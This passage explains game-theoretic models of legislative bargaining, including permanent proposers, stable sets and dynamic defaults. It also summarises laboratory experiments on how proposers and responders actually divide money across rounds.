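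The chance of another round has to be high for this to work. If it were one-half, she could offer Dan 4 dollars, keep 2 and leave Eve with nothing. Dan would keep the 4 dollars if the game ended there and lose them to her if it continued, so the offer would be worth as much to him as 2 dollars for certain. Her own expected share would be 4 dollars.

The same reasoning applies to Alice, Bob and Carol, who again start with 40, 30 and 20 cents. The permanent proposer starts with 10 cents, has no vote and needs two of their three votes. She proposes nothing for Alice, 30 cents each for Bob and Carol, and 40 for herself. Bob loses nothing and Carol gains 10 cents, so both vote yes. To take Bob's money afterwards, the proposer would need Carol's vote as well as Alice's. Carol would refuse, because the proposer could then take her money too.

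The proposer leaves Carol with only 20 cents in the one-round game but cannot do so here. If Bob had 30 cents and Carol 20, the proposer could later cut Bob to 20 with the votes of Alice and Carol, who would lose nothing. Bob therefore votes no unless Carol gets as much as he does.

| Rounds allowed (T) | Alice | Bob | Carol | Proposer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 80 |
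| 3 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| No last round | 0 | 30 | 30 | 40 |

In a larger legislature, the protected group has to be just large enough to defeat a proposal. Diermeier and Fong give an example with five members and ten dollars, where the default is 0 for the proposer and 1, 2, 3 and 4 for the others. With one round, the proposer would get 7 dollars. With no last round, one equilibrium gives her 4, three of the other members 2 each and the last member nothing. She needs two votes besides her own, and the member with nothing will always vote with her. But if she took the 2 dollars from one of the protected three, two members would have nothing, and with their votes she could then take the other two protected members' money as well. Those two therefore refuse to help her.

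Diermeier and Fong also find equilibria in which the proposer chooses her coalitions at random and eventually gets almost everything. When coalitions are random, a voter who protects a colleague today cannot count on that colleague's help later. These equilibria disappear if the legislature must first decide whether to put the issue on its agenda.

### Policies that can last

In these examples, a division lasts if the proposer cannot replace it with another lasting division that would pass. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's stable set, introduced in 1944, makes this idea precise. Say that one policy improves on another if the proposer and a majority of voters all strictly prefer it. A set of policies is stable if it meets two conditions:

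- No policy in the set improves on another policy in the set.
- For every policy outside the set, some policy in the set improves on it.

In the earlier example with four policies, the proposer ranks them w, x, y, z, from best to worst, and a majority prefers each policy to the next one on her list. But a majority also prefers y to w, and all three voters prefer z to w.

Ali and colleagues solve the same example without a deadline, using rules from a 2014 paper by Vincent Anesi and Daniel Seidmann. Bargaining ends when the proposer offers the existing default or the voters reject a proposal. If bargaining never ended, everyone would be worse off than under any policy.

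- If the default is w, the proposer stops, because she has her favourite.
- If the default is x, she proposes w and it passes.
- If the default is y, she can get neither x nor w. Either would lead to w, and a majority prefers y to w.
- If the default is z, she proposes y, which passes because voters know that it will last. They would refuse x or w, because both lead to w, which they like less than z.

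The stable set therefore consists of w and y. The proposer would like to replace y with w, but a majority would not. As for the divisions outside the set, w improves on x and y improves on z.

| Starting default | One round | Two rounds | Three or more rounds | No last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | y | x | w | y |
| y | x | w | w | y |
| x | w | w | w | w |
| w | w | w | w | w |

Starting from y, the proposer does worse without a deadline than with a single round. In a one-round game, she can propose x and voters can trust that it will be the final policy. Without a deadline, she cannot commit to stopping at x, because everyone knows she would then propose w.

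### More rounds help, but endless rounds do not

Ali and colleagues prove a general version of this comparison. For any starting default, adding a round to a finite game never lowers the permanent proposer's payoff, but a game with no last round never gives her more than a one-round game. Unless the number of rounds makes no difference from any starting default, there is at least one default from which she does better with two rounds than with one, and better with one than with no last round.

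With one round, the proposer gets her favourite among the default and the policies that a majority prefers to it. With no last round, she can choose only those of these policies that are in the stable set, so she cannot do better than with one round. In a finite game, each additional round lets her make one more improvement, so it cannot hurt her.

The theorem assumes that there are finitely many policies and that nobody is indifferent between any two. *Dynamic Bargaining and External Stability with Veto Players* (Anesi and Duggan, 2015) shows that under these assumptions the link between lasting policies and the stable set holds for any voting rule if the players are patient. It also shows that letting players choose at random makes essentially no difference.

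Dividing a dollar does not satisfy these assumptions, even in whole cents, because ties are common. Diermeier and Fong's equilibria without random choices still follow the theorem's ranking. In the six-dollar example, the proposer gets 4 dollars with one round, 6 with two and 2 with no last round. But their equilibria with random coalitions can reverse the ranking, because the proposer gets almost everything when there is no last round. These equilibria depend on ties, since Anesi and Duggan find none when preferences are strict. For money, then, removing the last round may or may not protect the voters.

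The protection also depends on whether the voters know when bargaining will end. An endless game can represent negotiations that have the same chance of stopping after every round. But three rounds' notice of the deadline is enough for the proposer to take the whole dollar, so the voters are safer if the end is unexpected. An unexpected end seems more likely when a government might fall at any moment than when the bargaining is over an annual budget.

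### A new dollar every round

Many public programmes carry over from one year to the next by default. Battaglini and Palfrey (2011), in *The dynamics of distributive politics*, give the examples of pension, health and disability plans, which remain in force until a legislature changes them. In this version of the game, players receive money in every round, so a division matters both for what they receive now and for the default it sets for the next round.

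Kalandrakis (2004), in *A three-player dynamic majoritarian bargaining game*, studies such a legislature with three members. Each round brings a new dollar, and each member is equally likely to be drawn as the proposer. If at least two members vote for her proposal, they divide the dollar as she proposed. Otherwise, they divide it as they did in the previous round. Either way, that division becomes the next default, and the game has no last round.

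Earlier work suggested that such a legislature would settle on a compromise. David Baron showed in 1996 that when the decision is a single number, such as a tax rate, policy moves to the median member's favourite. But when members divide money, Kalandrakis found a Markov equilibrium in which, after a few rounds, each round's proposer takes the whole dollar.

Suppose Ann received the whole dollar last round, and the draw now picks Bob, who proposes to take everything. Carol gets nothing whether she accepts or refuses, so she votes yes and the proposal passes. If the draw picks Carol next, she does the same with Ann's vote. Once one player has the whole dollar, the other two have nothing, so any proposer can find another player who loses nothing by voting yes.

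The way into this pattern is less obvious. Kalandrakis (2001), in *On The Centrality of Policy Outcomes in Dynamic Majoritarian Bargaining Games*, an earlier version, gives formulas for every starting default. With δ = 0.9 and an equal split at the start, one possible path, in cents, is:

| Round | Proposer | Ann | Bob | Carol | Other yes vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | – |
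| 1 | Ann | 76.7 | 23.3 | 0 | Bob |
| 2 | Carol | 0 | 23.3 | 76.7 | Bob |
| 3 | Bob | 0 | 100 | 0 | Ann |
| 4 | Ann | 100 | 0 | 0 | Carol |
| 5 | Carol | 0 | 0 | 100 | Bob |

In round one, Bob accepts 23.3 cents although he could keep 33.3 by refusing. The new default makes him a cheap partner for Carol. If she is drawn to propose next, she will offer him 23.3 cents again, and this may happen several times before somebody takes the whole dollar. These later payments are worth 10 cents to him now, which offsets the 10 cents he gives up by accepting.

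In round two, Carol takes Ann's 76.7 cents and lets Bob keep his 23.3. She could win Ann's vote instead, but Ann would want about 52 cents for it.

In round three, Bob needs only one vote to take everything. Ann has nothing to lose from supporting him, and a yes vote is worth 7.7 cents to her, although it brings her no money in that round. If she refused, Bob would still have 23.3 cents in the default, and she would have to pay for a vote if the draw picked her next. Once Bob has everything, Ann could get Carol's vote for free.

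If the draw had picked Ann or Bob in round two, that player could have taken the whole dollar immediately. Whenever exactly one player has nothing, there is a two-thirds chance that someone takes the whole dollar in the next round. From an equal split, it takes an average of 2.5 rounds for one player to get everything, and no starting default has a longer average. The players end up in the same pattern for every discount factor below 1, including when they care only about the present.

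The first proposer gets 76.7 cents, more than the 70 cents she would get in Baron and Ferejohn's game at the same discount factor. Later proposers have an even larger advantage, 66.7 cents over an equal share, but only in the rounds when they propose. Since everyone has the same chance of proposing, each player still averages a third of the dollar in the long run.

Ties matter here too. As in the ultimatum game, voters who have nothing must accept an offer of nothing if the dollar is perfectly divisible, but they may hold out for a coin if it is not. A small payment here reaches the voter at the end of the round, unlike the permanent proposer's small bribes in a game with one final payout.

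Kalandrakis suggests this result may help explain why legislatures often use a fixed default for budgets, such as no spending, instead of the previous year's division. A fixed default prevents an extreme division in one year from letting the next year's proposer win votes without offering those voters a share.

### Markov equilibria that end in compromise

Kalandrakis left open whether other Markov equilibria give different payoffs. Later work found that they do, and that the game can settle on an equal split, a lasting coalition or something in between.

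*Fully absorbing dynamic compromise* (Richter 2014) allows proposals that leave part of the dollar unspent. If the players are patient enough, the game then has a Markov equilibrium in which they reach an equal split from any starting default and stay there. Waste lets players respond to a greedy proposal by cutting one person's share without giving the money to somebody else. The result also holds for other voting thresholds except unanimity, and when the same player is likely to propose again, as long as the proposer is not fixed forever.

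Players may also compromise because they dislike large swings in their income. Battaglini and Palfrey cite an equilibrium found by Renee Bowen and Zaki Zahran in which this dislike leads to more equal divisions. It requires at least five players and holds for a range of discount factors. A player who gives others more today makes the default harder to overturn, which protects her own share when somebody else proposes.

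Players can also compromise when they waste nothing and don't mind swings. Suppose they treat three divisions as settled: 50 cents each for Ann and Bob, for Ann and Carol, or for Bob and Carol. Anyone with 50 cents in a settled division votes against replacing it. If the default is not settled, the next proposer moves to one of these three. Ann would leave out Bob, Bob would leave out Carol, and Carol would leave out Ann.

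Suppose the default gives Ann and Bob 50 cents each. Carol might offer Ann the whole dollar for one round to break up her coalition with Bob. Ann would gain 50 cents today, but the new default would not be settled, so she would have one chance in three of getting nothing from the next round onward. If δ is at least 0.75, her expected loss is at least as large as her gain, so she can refuse. Carol might instead propose the settled division that gives 50 cents each to Ann and herself. Ann is indifferent between the two coalitions and keeps the existing one. Offering Ann an extra cent would not change her mind, because the new default would then not be settled.

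These strategies depend only on the default and the current proposal, so they form a Markov equilibrium. They also work for other amounts, as long as two players get the same share and the third gets less. For example, the settled divisions could give two players 34 cents and the third 32. The players then need a discount factor of at least 0.99, because the third player gets only 2 cents a round less than the others. So there is a continuum of Markov equilibria, ranging from a coalition that excludes one player to an almost equal split. Anesi and Duggan later proved that a continuum is common in games of this kind when the players are patient.

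In some games, no policy lasts forever. Anesi and Duggan (2015) give an example in which three players choose among three policies. Whichever policy is the default, two players want to move to the next one in a cycle, so the policy changes with probability two-thirds in every round. Such cycles are impossible if one player can veto any change.

The Markov restriction gave a single division when three players had to agree under a closed rule, but here it allows both Kalandrakis's rotating winner and an almost equal split. Predicting the division therefore requires a further assumption, such as one about how indifferent voters behave or which divisions the players already regard as settled.

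### What memory adds

If players can also remember who proposed what, they can maintain an exactly equal split without wasting any money. Dennis Epple and Michael Riordan wrote about cooperation and punishment under repeated majority voting in 1987. In an earlier version of *The Dynamics of Distributive Politics*, Battaglini and Palfrey (2006) credit them with introducing this bargaining procedure.

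Suppose three players split every dollar equally and punish anyone who gets a different division passed. Once one of the other two is drawn as proposer, those two take 50 cents each from then on and the offender gets nothing. If one of them refuses to do this, that player is punished instead.

Ann could gain at most the whole dollar in each round until the draw picks Bob or Carol. At δ = 0.75, this is worth no more to her than a third of the dollar in every round, and at higher discount factors it is worth less than that. Patient players therefore keep the equal split.

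A Markov strategy cannot include this punishment. If the default gives Ann and Bob 50 cents each, either of them could have proposed it, so the players cannot single out the offender. Allowing memory makes the punishment possible, but the theory then predicts even less, since players could use similar punishments to maintain unequal divisions.

### A laboratory test

Battaglini and Palfrey tested this game with 57 Princeton students in five sessions. The students divided 60 points in groups of three, and the computer chose the first default at random. In each round, everyone entered a proposal, the computer selected one, and the group voted between it and the default. The experimenter then rolled a die to decide whether the game continued. The chance of another round was 0.75 in four sessions and 0.83 in one. Students received money for all the points they earned, and the computer formed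 new groups after each game.

Two sessions offered only four divisions at a time. One menu contained an equal split of 20 points each and the three divisions that give two players 30 points each and the third nothing. The other menu contained the equal split and the three divisions that give one player 30 points and the other two 15 each.

A majority gains by leaving the equal split on the first menu, but not on the second. Battaglini and Palfrey therefore predict that, if players care only about their expected points, groups on the first menu will leave an equal split immediately and never return, while groups on the second will keep an equal split if they start there. These predictions assume that voters toss a coin when indifferent and that proposers treat equally good choices alike.

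The results mostly followed this pattern. Groups chose the equal split in 8 percent of rounds on the first menu and 63 percent on the second. When the equal split was already the default, they kept it 51 percent of the time on the first menu and 94 percent on the second. Voters chose the option that gave them more points in the current round in 96 percent of cases. When they could choose between 30 points in a coalition and 20 in an equal split, 85 percent chose the 30.

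The other three sessions allowed any division into whole points. Here Kalandrakis's prediction failed:

| Division chosen | Chance of another round 0.75 | Chance of another round 0.83 |
|---|---|---|
| One player gets most of the points | 26% | 11% |
| Two players share most of the points | 64% | 46% |
| Nearly equal split | 10% | 43% |

Nearly equal defaults also lasted longer when another round was more likely. When the chance of another round was 0.83, they led to another nearly equal division 88 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent when the chance was 0.75. This suggests that students thought about future rounds when they made proposals. However, only one session, with 12 students, used the higher chance, so part of the difference may reflect who took part.

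Students who already had most of the points usually proposed to keep them, and most votes went to the option that gave the voter more points immediately, so a preference for fairness does not explain the results well. Battaglini and Palfrey argue instead that the students disliked swings in their earnings. They solve the game numerically for players who get less satisfaction from each additional point. When this effect is strong, groups move from one player taking everything to a coalition, and then to a nearly equal split that almost always lasts.

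They estimate an effect about as strong as if students valued each round's points at their square root. Such a player would trade a one-in-three chance of 60 points for a certain 6.7 points, and so would much prefer 20 points in every round to Kalandrakis's rotation. The estimated model matches many, but not all, of the observed changes. With a 0.83 chance of continuing, it predicts that a division giving one player most of the points will almost never lead to another such division. In the experiment this happened about half the time, although only 36 rounds began with such a default.

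The square-root explanation is also questionable because students received their total earnings. A good round could offset a bad one, so a student who worried only about total pay would care less about each round's points than the estimate implies.

Lasting coalitions could explain some of the behaviour even if players don't dislike swings in their points. The equilibrium with three settled coalitions exists at both chances of continuing, even for players who care only about their expected points. On the first menu, coalition members who proposed a coalition chose their current partner 76 percent of the time, although switching would have given them the same number of points. But in this equilibrium coalitions never break up, and in the sessions with free division they often did. The same two players shared most of the points in the next round 56 percent of the time when the chance of continuing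 was 0.83, and 35 percent when it was 0.75.

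## What people do in the laboratory

Battaglini and Palfrey's students divided a new sum in every round. In most other bargaining experiments, the players divide a single sum under a closed rule. Students usually play the same game 10 to 20 times for real money, with anonymous partners who change after each game. The experimenter often shrinks the sum after each rejection to make delay costly.

Even with a single round, proposers do much worse than the theory predicts. *Nominal Bargaining Power, Selection Protocol and Discounting in Legislative Bargaining* (Frechette, Kagel and Morelli, 2003) summarises earlier ultimatum experiments, in which responders typically received around 40 percent of the money and consistently refused offers below 30 to 40 percent. A proposer who keeps 60 cents of a dollar has an advantage of 10 cents instead of the predicted 50.

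### Two players and up to five rounds

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton tested whether a second round would bring behaviour closer to the theory in *Fairness or Gamesmanship in Bargaining* (1984; results published in a journal in 1985). Pairs of students divided 100 pence. If the responder refused the first offer, he made one of his own, but only 25 pence remained to divide. He could take all 25 pence in that round, so the theory predicts an opening offer of 25 pence.

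In the first game, the most common opening offer was 50 pence. The experimenters then let the responders make the opening offer in a second game, and the most common offer was close to 25 pence. Their experience as responders had presumably taught these students how little a refusal was worth. But the instructions had also told them they would be doing the experimenters a favour by maximising their own winnings, which may have discouraged generosity.

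In *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Theory of Bargaining* (1988), Neelin, Sonnenschein and Spiegel repeated the two-round game and added longer ones. They chose the sums so that the predicted opening offer was always $1.25 out of $5.

| Rounds allowed (T) | Sum available in each round | Predicted opening offer | Most common opening offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $5.00, $1.25 | $1.25 | About $1.25 |
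| 3 | $5.00, $2.50, $1.25 | $1.25 | $2.50 |
| 5 | $5.00, $1.70, $0.58, $0.20, $0.07 | $1.25 | $1.70 |

In the three-round game, the first proposer could take the whole $1.25 in round three. The responder would therefore have to offer her $1.25 of the $2.50 in round two, leaving $1.25 for himself. The theory predicted behavior well with two rounds and badly with three or five.

Ochs and Roth (1989) ran a larger experiment in which pairs divided $30. Each player had a discount factor of 0.4 or 0.6, and the game lasted two or three rounds, making eight versions. The predicted opening offers ranged from 16 to 60 percent of the money. The actual offers tended to lie between the prediction and an even split, and varied little with the discount factors or the number of rounds.

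Responders rejected 16 percent of the opening offers. After 81 percent of these rejections, they proposed a division that would give them less money than they had just refused. Ochs and Roth found the same pattern when they reanalysed the earlier experiments. Responders had rejected 15 percent of opening offers in the experiment of Binmore, Shaked and Sutton and 14 percent in that of Neelin and colleagues, and most of these rejections were also followed by counterproposals that were worse for the responder than the rejected offer.

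### Fairness or limited foresight

*Considerations of Fairness and Strategy* (Prasnikar and Roth, 1992) describes the debate these results started about how far a theory of actual behaviour has to include people's ideas of fairness. The main alternative to the fairness explanation is that people care about money but do not reason back from the last round.

The offers in the table are consistent with proposers looking only one round ahead. If round two were the last, the responder could take everything available in it, so a proposer who ignores later rounds offers him that amount. This calculation is correct in the two-round game. In the five-round game it gives $1.70, which is neither half of the $5 nor the equilibrium offer, so that game provides the best evidence for limited foresight. The three-round game cannot distinguish limited foresight from even splitting, because both lead to an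 offer of $2.50.

Limited foresight does not explain the worse counterproposals. Suppose a responder with δ = 0.4 refuses 30 cents and then proposes to split the dollar evenly. His half is worth only 20 cents by then. He could see this without predicting anyone else's behaviour, because he makes the next proposal himself. Ochs and Roth suggest that responders care about more than money. A responder may, for example, be willing to give up 10 cents to avoid accepting an insulting offer.

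If responders refuse low offers for such reasons, a proposer who cares only about money should make higher ones. Near-equal offers therefore don't show that proposers themselves want to be fair. Agranov and colleagues describe a 1994 experiment by Matthew Spiegel and colleagues, which suggests that proposers aim for equality when their bargaining position is weak and equality is therefore also in their interest.

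### Testing the effect of a third round

Adding a third round to a two-round game lets the first proposer also make the last offer, so she should offer much less at the start. Heggedal and McKay (2024), in *Discounting in finite-time bargaining experiments*, tested this prediction with three ways of penalizing delay. In the first, which repeated three of Ochs and Roth's games, the money shrank after a rejection. In the second, the players continued bargaining immediately but received their payment a week or a month later. In the third, they waited a week before the next round.

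In the first two kinds, 300 students in Oslo and Copenhagen played 1,500 games. The third was an online experiment in which 100 people played 250 games. When the cost came from waiting, Heggedal and McKay estimated the discount factors from people's choices between earlier and later payments.

| Cost of delay | Rounds allowed (T) | δ of proposer and responder | Predicted opening offer | Average opening offer | Offers rejected |
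|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less money | 2 | 0.6, 0.4 | 40% | 42.3% | 12% |
| Less money | 3 | 0.6, 0.4 | 16% | 43.4% | 13% |
| Less money | 2 | 0.6, 0.6 | 60% | 45.4% | 23% |
| Later payment | 2 | 0.87, 0.84 | 83.6% | 46.4% | 28% |
| Later payment | 3 | 0.87, 0.84 | 10.9% | 44.5% | 36% |
| Later payment | 2 | 0.87, 0.87 | 87.0% | 49.5% | 36% |
| Later bargaining | 2 | 0.89, 0.89 | 89.3% | 45.6% | 29–36% |
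| Later bargaining | 3 | 0.89, 0.89 | 9.5% | 44.4% | 29–36% |

The third round made no significant difference in any of the three comparisons. Proposers asked for between 50 and 58 percent of the money in every game, although the theory predicted 11 percent in some games and 90 percent in others. Making the responder more patient raised offers slightly, but the effect was significant in only some of the statistical tests. The online results are the least reliable, because around half of the participants dropped out between sessions and a computer program answered for them.

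Heggedal and McKay argue that a concern for fairness could change the size of the predicted offers but not the direction in which a third round should move them. This is not quite right if responders have a firm minimum, such as refusing anything below 40 percent in every round, and proposers know it. In the games where the money shrinks, a responder can expect at most 36 percent from waiting, so the best opening offer is 40 percent whether there are two rounds or three. This is close to what the students offered.

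But when payment comes later, the same minimum implies opening offers of about 50 percent with two rounds and 40 percent with three. Actual offers differed by only 2 percentage points between the two games, so a fairness minimum with full backward induction explains only some of the results. Most proposers seem to have started from an even split and asked for a little more, whatever the number of rounds.

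*Early or Late Conflict Settlement in a Variety of Games* reports an experiment with eight alternating-offer games in which people responded strongly to announced changes in the rules. It attributes these responses to norms of fairness and efficiency rather than strategy. People may therefore notice that a game has changed without working out its equilibrium.

The theory does somewhat better when there is no last round. Heggedal and McKay cite a 2023 experiment by Jeongbin Kim, Wooyoung Lim and Sebastian Schweighofer-Kodritsch, in which delayed payments changed the bargaining broadly as Rubinstein's model predicts. In *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* (2007), Binmore, Swierzbinski and Tomlinson gave players unequal discount factors and found that learning, rationality and fairness all affected the result. By assuming that players adjusted to recent experience, they could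 predict fairly well whether the next opening proposal would be above or below the last agreement. To predict the size of the change, they also had to assume that players tended to refuse unequal offers.

### Three players and majority rule

Under majority voting, a proposer can also gain by leaving somebody out. Frechette and colleagues tested Baron and Ferejohn's game with three players, $30 and no last round. All three players entered a proposal, the computer picked one, and they voted on it. In the main version δ was 1, so in the stationary equilibrium the proposer keeps two-thirds of the money and gives one partner the remaining third.

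Experienced subjects learned to leave one player out. They gave money to only one partner in 85 percent of proposals and divided it equally among all three players in only 5 percent. But proposers gave their partners more than the theory predicts. In accepted proposals they kept an average of 49 percent in their first session and 55 percent when they returned with experience. Their advantage over an equal share was therefore at most about 22 cents in the dollar, compared with a predicted 33.

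The voting explains why proposers did not ask for more. Responders refused almost every offer below a third, accepted an offer of exactly a third about half the time, and still refused many offers between a third and a half. Frechette and colleagues calculate that, given these votes, a proposer would earn the most by keeping between 50 and 55 percent, which is very close to what proposers actually kept.

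Halving the value of the money after each rejection (δ = 0.5) should raise the proposer's share from 67 to 83 percent. Among experienced proposers, the average share they asked for in the last three games was only slightly higher with discounting, at 61 percent compared with 55 percent without it. Responders accepted lower offers when the money lost value, but they rarely accepted much less than a third, although in a stationary equilibrium they would accept a sixth.

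Another version gave two players 45 votes each and the third player 9. Any two could still form a majority, so the theory predicts the same shares as before. The sociologist William Gamson, by contrast, had argued that coalition partners divide the gains in proportion to the votes they bring. Frechette and colleagues found that players with 45 votes asked for slightly more at first, but the difference disappeared with experience. Subjects largely recognized who had real bargaining power, but they did not use it fully.

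### When a failed proposer has no second chance

In *One Bite at the Apple*, Kim (2022) had students at the University of California, Irvine play a finite game in which a player whose proposal fails cannot propose again. Groups of three or seven had as many rounds as members, and the money shrank by 20 percent after each rejection. The first proposer's predicted share is then 60 percent under majority rule and 20 percent under unanimity, whatever the group's size.

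| Players | Votes needed | Equal share | Predicted share of first proposer | Average share in proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 33.3% | 60% | 43.6% |
| 7 | 4 | 14.3% | 60% | 24.8% |
| 3 | 3 | 33.3% | 20% | 35.3% |
| 7 | 7 | 14.3% | 20% | 15.7% |

On average, proposers received roughly 10 percentage points more than an equal share under majority rule and 1 or 2 points more under unanimity, although the predicted advantages ranged from −13 to +46 points. These averages leave out the proposals that groups rejected. Groups accepted 87 percent of first proposals under majority rule, 72 percent under unanimity with three players and 63 percent under unanimity with seven.

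Kim uses the three-player unanimity game to test whether proposers care about fairness. In equilibrium, the proposer gets less than an equal share because the two responders gain from waiting. A proposer who wanted both to follow the equilibrium and to reduce inequality would keep between 20 and 33.3 percent. But only 5 percent of proposals gave the proposer less than an equal share, and some of those seem to have been mistakes.

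This is good evidence against the idea that proposers try to be fair by working out the equilibrium and then moving part of the way towards equality, but weaker evidence against an equal-split norm. The average offer of 35.3 percent is very close to a third, and responders usually accepted what they were offered, although in theory they should have rejected anything below 40 percent.

Kim also finds signs that players retaliate against a proposer whose first proposal fails. In the three-player majority game, this proposer has little bargaining power left in round two, so she should accept the smallest share in exchange for her vote. Yet 29 of the 35 round-two proposals that paid only one partner (83 percent) left her out. For comparison, Kim ran a two-round game in which the computer randomly chose one player who could not propose. Proposals that paid only one partner left this player out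 44 percent of the time.

Markov equilibria exclude such retaliation. But few groups reached round two, and those that did had just rejected a proposal, so they may not have been typical. Evidence from other experiments is mixed. In a 2022 pooled analysis of Baron–Ferejohn experiments, which Kim cites, Andrzej Baranski and Rebecca Morton also found retaliation when the players could not communicate. But Frechette and colleagues found that proposers chose the previous proposer about as often as the third player.

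A single refusal may also make proposers more cautious. In 15 groups, somebody refused a share that was worth more than waiting. The other members of these groups then cut the gap between their own share and their partner's from 8.7 tokens to 4.1 on average, though with so few cases the effect is statistically weak.

### One, two or three rounds

The experiment by Agranov and colleagues comes closest to isolating the effect of extra rounds. It had three players, majority rule and no discounting. In most of the games, the players knew who would propose in the next round.

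Agranov and colleagues did part of the backward induction for the subjects by setting different default payoffs in the shorter games:

- In the three-round game, everyone gets nothing if all proposals fail.
- In the two-round game, the player who never proposes gets 90 percent if both proposals fail, and the two proposers get 5 percent each. This is roughly what the players would face if the third player were going to make a final proposal.
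- In the one-round game, the proposer and one responder get 5 percent if the proposal fails, and the other responder gets 90, roughly as if he were going to propose next.

With one round, the proposer should buy the vote that costs 5 percent and keep 95 percent. With two rounds, she should take everything with the vote of the player whose default is 90. His position is weak despite his high default, because the second proposer would leave him out. With three rounds, she should again take everything. A proposer who reasoned backward correctly would therefore keep at least 95 percent in all three games.

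The subjects were students at UC Irvine and at Caltech, where students have much higher mathematics scores on average. They played each game 15 or 20 times, and the results below come from the second half of each session. The observed shares are averages over first proposals that passed.

| University | Rounds allowed (T) | What players know about the next proposer | Predicted share | Observed share |
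|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech | 1 | – | 95% | 70.0% |
| Caltech | 2 | Who it is | 100% | 60.2% |
| Caltech | 3 | Who it is | 100% | 50.2% |
| UC Irvine | 1 | – | 95% | 60.9% |
| UC Irvine | 2 | Who it is | 100% | 49.5% |
| UC Irvine | 3 | Who it is | 100% | 42.8% |
| UC Irvine | 3 | One player it is not: the first proposer | 54% | 43.1% |
| UC Irvine | 3 | One player it is not: a responder | 92% | 44.1% |
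| UC Irvine | 3 | Nothing | 67% | 41.1% |

Each extra round lowered the first proposer's share by about 10 percentage points at Caltech and by 7 to 11 at UC Irvine. Knowing the next proposer in advance should be worth 33 points with three rounds, but it was worth less than 2.

Divisions also became more equal when the game had more rounds. Agranov and colleagues count a division as equal within a coalition if two players get half each or all three get a third. At Caltech, such divisions rose from 22 percent of first-round agreements in the one-round game to 52 percent in the three-round game. At UC Irvine, they rose from 13 to 81 percent. Even in the three-round game, many of these divisions left one player with nothing. At UC Irvine, 42 percent of first-round agreements in that game gave two players half each, and 39 percent gave everyone a third.

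Proposers also found it harder to see whose vote was cheaper when there was more than one round. With one round, nearly everyone who paid only one partner chose the right one. With two, 88 percent chose correctly at Caltech but only about a third did at UC Irvine, where most proposers chose the player with the small default payoff. This was a mistake because that player would propose next. With three rounds and different first and second proposers, 75 percent chose correctly at Caltech and 54 percent at UC Irvine, where random choice would have given 50 percent.

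Responders also took less account of their own strength when the game had three rounds instead of one. With one round, a responder in a strong position was much more likely to refuse the same offer than a responder in a weak position. With three rounds, this difference was smaller at Caltech and disappeared at UC Irvine.

### Why an equal offer can pay best

Agranov and colleagues explain the move towards equality by proposers' uncertainty about what responders will accept. Suppose a proposer thinks that each responder has a minimum acceptable share but does not know what it is. She considers all values from zero up to some limit of at least half the dollar equally likely, so the chance that a responder accepts a share x rises in proportion to x. If the proposal fails, she expects to receive d.

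Compared with a rejection, an accepted offer of x to one responder gains her 1 − x − d. She therefore chooses x to make

x·(1 − x − d)

as large as possible, which gives x = (1 − d)/2. She keeps (1 + d)/2. If she expects nothing after a rejection, the best offer is exactly half. If she expects 20 cents, she offers 40 and keeps 60.

She does best to offer all of this money to one player. Dividing it between two responders makes each less likely to accept, and she needs only one of their votes. But she loses less by splitting three ways when she is uncertain what they will accept. If each responder's minimum is independent and equally likely to be any amount up to a dollar, and d is zero, an even split with one partner gives her 25 cents on average and an equal split among three gives her 18.5. The difference is 6.5 cents, compared with 16.7 if both proposals were sure to pass. A slight preference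 for fairness might then be enough for her to include everyone.

The voting data show how the best offer changed. The next table uses Agranov and colleagues' estimates of the voters' behaviour to compare two offers. In one, the proposer keeps 76 cents of the dollar and gives 24 to the weaker partner. In the other, they split the dollar evenly. The expected payoffs include what first proposers received on average after a rejection.

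| University and rounds | 76–24 offer: chance of passing | 76–24 offer: proposer's expected payoff | 50–50 offer: chance of passing | 50–50 offer: proposer's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech, 1 | 83% | 64 cents | 98% | 49 cents |
| Caltech, 3 | 11% | 32 cents | 82% | 46 cents |
| UC Irvine, 1 | 85% | 65 cents | 99% | 50 cents |
| UC Irvine, 3 | 1% | 28 cents | 76% | 45 cents |

With one round, the greedy offer is worth about 15 cents more than the even split, but with three rounds it is worth 14 to 17 cents less. Agranov and colleagues calculate that at Caltech the best possible offer lets the proposer keep 76 percent with one round, 69 with two and 53 with three. At UC Irvine the figures are 73, 59 and 51. Proposers who paid only the weaker partner kept nearly these shares on average. Much of the move towards equality was therefore a sensible response to how other people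 voted.

The simple model of uncertainty predicts an even split only if the proposer expects nothing after a rejection. In the three-round games, first proposers received about 27 percent on average when their proposals failed and somebody else proposed next. A proposer who knew this, but had no idea what the responders would accept, would keep about 63 percent. To explain the even splits, one has to assume either that proposers were too pessimistic about later rounds or that they knew voters would resist inequality.

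The votes support the second assumption. With one round, responders voted based on their own share and the strength of their position, and the inequality of the proposal made no detectable difference. With three rounds, they were less likely to accept the same share if the division was more unequal. Agranov and colleagues suggest that responders judge a proposal by how equal it is when they cannot work out how strong their position is.

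### Fairness, mistakes and the default payoffs

A general wish for fairness does not explain these results well. It should also affect one-round games, but in those games only 14 to 15 percent of proposals were equal within a coalition, and voters ignored inequality. Nor does it easily explain the most common three-round agreement, in which two players share the dollar and the third gets nothing.

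The default payoffs are a more serious problem for the complexity explanation. In the one-round and two-round games, the defaults are 5, 5 and 90 percent, so the players are visibly unequal. In the three-round game, all defaults are zero, so the players look alike. An equal split may therefore seem more natural in the three-round game, even to people who aren't confused by its length.

The comparison between one and two rounds avoids this problem because the defaults are the same. At UC Irvine, the share of proposals that were equal within a coalition rose from 14 to 51 percent when the second round was added, which is strong evidence that the extra round mattered. At Caltech it rose only from 15 to 25 percent. The big increase there came with the third round, when the share reached 60 percent in games where the first proposer did not also propose second. The defaults changed in the three-round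 game as well, so it is less certain how much of this increase was due to complexity. A three-round game with defaults of 5, 5 and 90 percent would help to separate the effect of complexity from that of the defaults.

Simple mistakes about which player is weak cannot explain the pattern either. In the two-round game at UC Irvine, most proposers chose the player with the small default, apparently because they thought he would accept a small share. If they had been confident of this, they could have offered him as little as proposers did in the one-round game. But about 78 percent of these proposals were even or nearly even splits.

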